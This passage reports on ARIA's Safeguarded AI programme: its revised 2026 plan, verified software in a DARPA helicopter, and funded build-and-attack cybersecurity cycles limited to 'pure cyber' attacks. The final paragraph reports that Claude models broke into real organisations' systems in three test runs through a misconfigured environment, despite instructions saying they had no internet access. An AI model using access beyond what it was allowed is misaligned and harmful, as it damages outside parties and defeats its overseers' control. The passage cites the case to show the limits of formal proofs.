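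Ammann has since become director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann writes that the plan changed because of the speed of AI progress and because governments now seem less likely to agree in time on requiring gatekeepers. Ammann does not cite a failure of world models, but the changes mean ARIA is putting less money into finding out whether they work for physical systems, at least until the programme ends in late 2027.

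Some of that work continues. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* website, one team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. The team is now looking for ways to use the models with industrial partners. The revised plan also lists Dickson's question of how a buyer can know that a proof is about the machine in front of them. Ammann had suggested cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, but the plan treats the question as open.

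Among the replies to these objections, proofs about code and hardware have the best record. A decade ago, a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, put seL4 and other verified components into real vehicles, including a helicopter that carries people. The components resisted professional attackers who tried to break in. This showed that attackers couldn't easily take over the helicopter's computers, but not that the helicopter would fly safely.

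ARIA is now funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. The *Safeguarded AI* (2026) call for proposals acknowledges that a specification may be incomplete, that attackers may use routes nobody considered, and that assumptions in the trusted computing base may fail. Teams therefore work in eight-week cycles. They build and verify software for six weeks, a separate team attacks it for one, and they spend the last week studying the results and choosing the next target. The first projects were due to start in September 2026.

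The call limits its claims to "pure cyber" attacks, which work by sending data to a system. ARIA estimates that these account for 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks. The definition excludes attacks that deceive staff, tamper with suppliers, or exploit physical side channels or misconfigured systems.

The last of these exclusions matters for AI agents. Krentsel and colleagues report that in three of 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment. A proof that the environment's software was correct could still have been valid in all three cases.
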